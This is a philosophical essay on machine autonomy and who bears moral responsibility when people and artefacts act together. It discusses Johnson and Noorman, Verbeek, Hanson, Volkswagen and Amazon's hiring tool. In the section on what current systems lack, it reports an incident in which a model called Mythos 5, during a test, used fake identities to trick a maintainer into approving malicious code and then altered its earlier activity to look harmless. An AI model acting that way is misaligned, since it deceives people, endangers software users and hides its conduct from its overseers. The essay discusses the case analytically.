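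Johnson and Noorman could accept nearly all of this, because it makes the same point as the example of the refrigerator and the power company. It does not refute their definition, which refers to independence from *immediate* human control and so allows any amount of human work before and after. A thermostat that runs by itself on Monday is independent in this sense even if someone has to repair it on Tuesday. Tollon himself later imagines a military drone that acts "autonomously" from take-off, although a human has programmed its target.

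In that example, the drone hits civilians because a person chose the wrong location, and Tollon points out that nobody would hold the drone responsible. He takes this to show that autonomy and moral responsibility are separate ideas. It does show this if autonomy means operational independence, but Johnson and Noorman make the same point. The example is a better answer to Robert Sparrow, whom Tollon quotes as saying that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand".

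Tollon's objection to the moral sense is more serious. He argues that Johnson's account brings in a disputed theory of free will. Libertarians about free will believe that people act freely only if prior causes do not determine their decisions, and that some human decisions are free in this way. Compatibilists think that a person can act freely even if everything has a cause, for instance when she acts on her own aims without coercion. If moral agency requires libertarian freedom, philosophers must settle one of their oldest disputes before they can say whether machines can be moral agents. Tollon would prefer an account of autonomy that does not require settling it, such as one based on the ability to govern oneself.

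He aims this at Johnson's 2006 article, where she identifies a freely formed intending to act as what computers lack. The position in the 2014 chapter is less clear. Johnson and Noorman write that human intentional behaviour is "outside the ordinary realm of material causality", which sounds libertarian or something stronger. They also say that philosophers are still asking whether humans are free at all, and they decline to address whether autonomy can be reduced to something simpler. One could read the remark about causality as a claim about explanation, like Brey's distinction between reasons and causes. But they are no longer neutral a few pages later, when they object that reducing responsibility to something artefacts could have would violate "something very fundamental" about it.

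So Tollon is right about the language, but the argument does not need it. A compatibilist can also say that running unattended is not the same as acting for reasons, and that a likeness between the two does not establish status. But if moral autonomy consists of abilities such as reflecting on one's aims and revising them, then whether a machine could have those abilities is an open question, and Johnson and Noorman can no longer call the idea of machine moral autonomy misconceived in advance.

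### What current systems lack

Formosa and colleagues offer an account of this kind without appealing to libertarian free will. They place autonomy on a spectrum. At one end is a self-driving car, which finds its way without the constant input a remote-controlled car needs. At the other are some mature humans, whose values are genuinely their own and who can reflect on them critically. Full autonomy requires a being to set and rank its own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and revise the principles by which it chooses. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose to drink a drop of water now or later but is not directing his own life.

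Formosa and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are close to self-driving cars in their degree of autonomy. People impose values on these systems through training and feedback, much as an oppressive upbringing imposes values on a person, but the systems also lack the ability to question and revise those values. A language model can produce the words "I respect myself" without having any self-respect.

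They even deny that current systems have basic agency, which they grant to a bacterium because it steers towards nutrients and away from harm in order to survive. Their case is less convincing here, because they describe AI systems as reactive and unable to adapt to new contexts. Fourie recounts an incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, involving an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity test, the model researched the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The model was adapting to its circumstances. But it was pursuing a goal that people had given it, so the incident does not count against the claim that such systems cannot set or revise their own ends.

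Formosa and colleagues do not think that machine autonomy must always fall short of moral autonomy. They imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has deliberated about its duty to prevent burns. A toaster can do too little to count as a moral agent, but a system that weighed competing principles across a wide range of new cases might be one in a limited sense, even without consciousness. They admit that such a system might only appear to deliberate. But they place moral autonomy on a spectrum, so a machine could approach it by degrees. Johnson and Noorman's sharp division between two senses of "autonomy" makes this gradual change hard to describe.

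### Not knowing how such machines would work

Johnson and Noorman complain that people imagine morally autonomous machines "without knowing how such machines would work". In 2014 those machines were hypothetical. Developers have since built systems whose behaviour invites comparison with moral autonomy, but they still cannot explain in detail how these systems reach particular decisions.

The complaint still counts against anyone who infers moral autonomy from behaviour. Johnson and Noorman observe that similarities between machines and humans are unsurprising, because humans build the machines to do tasks that humans conceived. This applies even more to language models, which learn from human writing. They would produce fluent talk about reasons and duties whether or not they could act for a reason, so the talk is weak evidence that they can.

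The argument is a much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility that a machine could be morally autonomous. Nobody knows how human moral autonomy works either, as Johnson and Noorman acknowledge, yet people still hold one another responsible. We can reasonably ask for more evidence from a machine, since other people resemble us in their bodies and upbringing as well as in what they say, but we do not need a complete theory of how the machine works. The conditions set out by Formosa and colleagues already suggest what to look for, such as whether a system can examine a goal its developers gave it and reject it for a reason of its own. In the Mythos 5 incident, a model found its own means to a goal, but the incident does not show whether the model could have questioned that goal.

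## Who is responsible when people and artefacts act together

Johnson and Noorman end their chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's volume with a case like the following. A man quarrels with his neighbour and shoots him dead with a pistol. He pulled the trigger, but he needed the pistol, and he had it because a factory made it, a shop sold it and legislators allowed the sale. Johnson and Noorman accept that one could treat the man and the gun together as the agent, or even the whole sociotechnical system, including the manufacturer, the seller and the policymakers. They worry that responsibility would then be "everywhere and nowhere".

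### Why Johnson and Noorman hold people to account

Johnson and Noorman argue on practical grounds that anyone who wants safer guns or better software should hold the people behind them to account, since blaming an artefact does nothing to improve the next one. People behave differently when they expect to have to account for their conduct, and artefacts behave as they do because of how people design and deploy them.

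Johnson and Noorman say that holding people responsible leads them to behave better whether one justifies responsibility "on utilitarian or non-utilitarian grounds". A utilitarian, who judges a practice by its consequences, justifies this one by the better conduct it produces. Someone who thinks that people deserve to answer for what they do will justify the practice differently, but it still influences conduct in the same way.

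The two justifications can conflict. A manufacturer might make safer pistols if courts blamed it for every shooting, including those that no design could have prevented. A utilitarian might welcome this, but anyone who cares about desert would call it unjust. Johnson and Noorman give a good reason to hold people responsible, but they don't explain how to decide which people to blame, or how much to blame each of them.

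Johnson and Noorman expect some readers to find their position conservative. They answer that it isn't, if people use it as "an anchor" for dealing with distributed responsibility, where many people each contribute to an outcome. This seems fair. They are conservative about what can be responsible, but asking gun makers and lawmakers to answer for their part in a shooting is more demanding than only jailing the gunman.

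### Does "contribution" mean more than cause?

In *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, Verbeek claims that moral agency is a "hybrid affair", which neither humans nor things have on their own, because technology helps to shape what people perceive, want and decide. He doesn't want to blame cars for traffic accidents, though he reports that people ask him whether he does at least once a month.

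Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound. A scan presents an unborn child in terms of measurements that indicate its health, such as the thickness of the fold at the nape of the neck, and so makes the child a possible patient. Where abortion is available, a congenital disease becomes suffering that the parents could prevent, and expecting a child comes to involve choosing whether to have it. The scan doesn't force anyone to have an abortion, but parents cannot return to the earlier situation, because declining the scan is now a decision too. Verbeek adds that nobody developed ultrasound to change abortion practices.

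When Verbeek writes that humans and things both "contribute to moral actions and decisions", Johnson and Noorman take him to mean causal efficacy or something very close to it. They are partly right, since their notion of causal efficacy is broad enough to include effects on how people think. But an ambulance also has causal efficacy, and it only helps people do what they already wanted to do, which is get a patient to hospital. The scan gives parents a question they did not have before and makes them responsible for something that used to be a matter of fate. Calling both of these "making a difference" is accurate, but it leaves out this contrast, which is what interests Verbeek.

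It doesn't follow that the parents and the scanner form a single agent. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, criticise Verbeek's earlier claim that humans and technologies no longer exist separately. They say he confuses what influences our beliefs with what exists. Many people's moral beliefs depend partly on what the Pope says, but those people and the Pope still exist separately.

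That answers the claim about existence well. Peterson and Spahn are less convincing when they treat technology's influence as mainly a matter of perception, like a thermal camera that shows heat escaping from a house without changing the house, because parents who can learn of a disease before birth have a choice that earlier parents lacked.

Illies and Meijers can explain this without a hybrid agent. A person's "action scheme", in their terms, is the range of actions open to that person in a situation, each more or less attractive. A doctor who makes a scan has first-order responsibility for that action and its effects, such as alarming the parents. The doctor also has second-order responsibility for changing the parents' action scheme, as do the engineers who developed the scanner. The parents remain fully responsible for what they choose. In the shooting, the man acted and is to blame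 for firing, while the maker and seller have second-order responsibility for making it possible for him to fire.

Peterson and Spahn object that giving someone new options is itself an action, so second-order responsibility is really first-order responsibility. Illies and Meijers may have to give up the term "second-order responsibility", but the engineers are still responsible for what they make possible. Peterson and Spahn's more serious objection is to Illies and Meijers' view that a situation can be morally better simply because it contains an additional good option. They imagine engineers inventing a clean source of energy that we know nobody will ever use, and they cannot see how it improves anything. Johnson and Noorman can avoid this problem because they don't need to rank situations by the options in them.

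### Why nobody imprisons the pistol

Illies and Meijers argue that if the man and his pistol together have moral agency, they should also be blameworthy together. But we do not imprison a murderer's pistol with him, and they think we shouldn't. They also ask Verbeek what sort of thing the combination is. If it is a new unity, it should have the abilities a moral agent needs, including the ability to reason. If it is only a hybrid, those abilities belong to one of its parts, and it is a mistake to attribute them to the whole.

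Verbeek replies that humans and artefacts have distinct roles in moral agency, and that we can recognise the pistol's role without blaming it. On his view, a man-with-a-pistol acted, and we can still blame the man. This avoids the absurd conclusion but separates moral agency from blame, much as Floridi does when he calls a machine accountable but not responsible. Verbeek is using "moral agency" in a weak sense, and in that sense Johnson and Noorman have little reason to disagree with him.

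Verbeek discusses a harder case, in which the technology is inside the person. Doctors treated a man with Parkinson's disease by implanting an electrode in his brain. His symptoms improved greatly, but he began having affairs and spending too much money, without really being aware that his behaviour had changed. With the device off, he was bedridden. Eventually, while it was off, he decided to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could live with it on and be protected from himself.

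Verbeek says that the man's intentions came from an entity that was half human and half technology. It does seem unfair to blame him for the spending in the ordinary way. Johnson and Noorman's argument helps explain why, since the prospect of having to account for his conduct could hardly influence a man who did not notice that it had changed. But it could influence him when the device was off, and he took responsibility then for what he might do with it on.

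Peterson and Spahn attribute all the agency in the shooting, and all the blame, to the man. They treat the pistol as a neutral tool, though only in the sense of their Weak Neutrality Thesis, which says that artefacts are never moral agents and are never responsible, but can affect the moral evaluation of an action. It matters morally whether the pistol was loaded, just as it matters whether a suitcase contains a nuclear bomb when a terrorist presses a button on it. "Neutral" is a confusing word for this position. Johnson and Noorman could accept nearly all of it, except the refusal to call the pistol a moral agent even in a weak sense.

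### Introna's warning about ontology

Introna agrees that society needs to hold people responsible, but he warns that this need should not persuade us that the world consists of free, intending humans and separate technical objects that then interact. He thinks that humans and things make each other what they are. On this view, the man became a gunman, and the pistol a murder weapon, through their relation to each other and to a society in which people keep pistols in drawers, and the action belongs to that whole arrangement. Introna would presumably still let a court convict the man, but he would also want to know what made the shooting possible.

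His own example is Turnitin, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism but that actually detects copied text. In one experiment it recognised only 48.4% of 15,308 fragments. Changing one word in the right place, often between the seventh and fourteenth words, could be enough to hide a copied sentence.

Fluent writers can easily make such changes. Introna argues that students writing in a second language tend to keep longer passages intact, for fear of losing the meaning, and that Turnitin therefore catches them more often. He infers this from how the program works and how people learn to write, but gives no detection rates for the two groups. If he is right, the result is unfair, even though teachers adopted the program to be fair and there is no reason to think its designers meant to discriminate.

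Introna criticises Johnson's 2006 article and its appeal to freely formed intentions. The same criticism is harder to make of the 2014 chapter, because Johnson and Noorman already accept there that people draw the line between humans and artefacts.

Johnson and Noorman say that an anthropocentric perspective is "essential" for maintaining human responsibility, and they use this as a reason to keep humans and artefacts in different categories. Introna warns against this kind of reasoning. They can defend it if they are only recommending a classification, since people may draw a line for a practical purpose as long as they admit it. But they also believe that humans have an autonomy which artefacts lack, and if that is true, the line is more than a useful convention. Most of the remaining disagreement is about human freedom, because Introna doubts that we can simply assume that human action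 is an exercise of it.

Johnson and Noorman disagree less with Introna about what to do. His proposals are all for people to carry out. He wants designers to build values into artefacts and make their workings visible, and the public to debate which technologies it should have. In the Turnitin case, Johnson and Noorman would look at the company that keeps its algorithm secret, the universities that bought the program and the teachers who treat a clean report as proof of honesty. Introna can explain why those teachers thought they were being fair, which an inquiry looking only for someone to blame might miss.

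### Hanson's composite doer

Hanson goes furthest, defining the doer of a deed in *Which Came First, the Doer or the Deed?* as whatever combination of humans and things the deed requires. When a blind man walks with a stick, the doer includes the stick, and when he reads Braille, it includes the raised markings on the page. Hanson thinks everyone agrees that responsibility for a deed lies with its doer. He concludes that when someone shoots a person, the shooter and the gun together are morally responsible.

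Hanson begins with a man on trial for attempted murder who testified that the knife did it, and he does not expect the defence to work. But he argues that leaving an artefact unpunished does not show that it has no responsibility. Courts decide whether a defendant is guilty before they decide on a sentence, so punishment cannot be the test of guilt. He says we punish only the human part of a combination of person and artefact because only that part can understand what is happening and why. To the objection that a pistol has no intentions, he replies that intending is an activity, which a combination can carry out if it includes a rational human being.

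Hanson's definition includes too much, because a deed requires many things. The man could not have shot his neighbour without the neighbour, so the definition, taken strictly, makes the victim partly responsible for his own murder. Hanson also says that different deeds have different doers, so the doer of the murder is gone once the shooting is over. Johnson and Noorman's argument requires an agent that lasts, because the expectation of being held to account can only influence someone who will still be there afterwards. Hanson could reply that the human part lasts, but then we are holding only the human being responsible.

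Hanson's better example is Eurotransplant, a computer system that ranks patients for donated organs by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance and the balance between countries. Illies and Meijers can assign second-order responsibility to its programmers. But Hanson asks who has first-order responsibility for giving a particular kidney to a particular patient, when the system normally makes that decision. Johnson and Noorman could say that the people who chose to rely on the system are responsible for relying on it. That answer is sensible, but in giving it they would concede that perhaps nobody made the decision about this patient.

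### Johnson's later view and the Volkswagen case

Hanson cites Johnson in support of his view, and her earlier work gave him some reason to. In 2005, she and Powers argued that some systems combine human and computer behaviour so closely that it is "impossible to disaggregate" the two when ascribing moral responsibility. In 2006, she wrote that computer systems can be "components of moral agency". The 2014 chapter is more cautious about treating a whole system as the agent.

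Johnson later returned to the idea with Verdicchio in *AI, agency and responsibility* (2019), where they propose a "triadic agency" that includes the causal agency of artefacts and the intentional agency of humans. They apply it to Volkswagen, which had installed software that made its diesel cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. They say that the software was an essential part of the wrongdoing and might be credited with agency in it. They then extend the case to imagined AI systems that become more and more autonomous.

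This looks like a change of emphasis more than position. "Causal agency" is close to what the 2014 chapter calls causal efficacy, and Johnson still attributes intentional agency to humans. But she is now more willing to describe people and software as acting together, which brings her closer to Verbeek. She can do this without adopting Hanson's view of blame because she keeps causal and intentional agency separate.

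In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues prefer to reserve the term "moral agent" for humans. They criticise Johnson, Floridi and Verbeek for tending to include the behaviour of computers fully in moral agency. This criticism does not fit triadic agency well, because Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish the software's contribution from the human one.

Volkswagen is a fairly easy case, because people wrote the software in order to cheat. Fritz and colleagues describe a harder one. Amazon developed a program to rate job applicants, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Fritz and colleagues do not think that Amazon meant to discriminate. They list eight candidates for responsibility when a system of this kind does harm:

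- the AI system itself
- the users, who may have to work with a system they do not understand
- the managers who decide to use it
- the organisation
- the data scientists
- the people who supplied the training data, often without knowing it
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithms

Johnson and Noorman's argument rules out the system itself, but not the people involved. It gives some help in choosing among them, because the threat of blame could not have influenced people who didn't know they were supplying data, but it might have led managers to test the program before using it. The argument is less useful if the engineers could not foresee what the program would learn and the managers could not understand it. Each of them might then have a reasonable excuse, and it could still turn out that no one is responsible.
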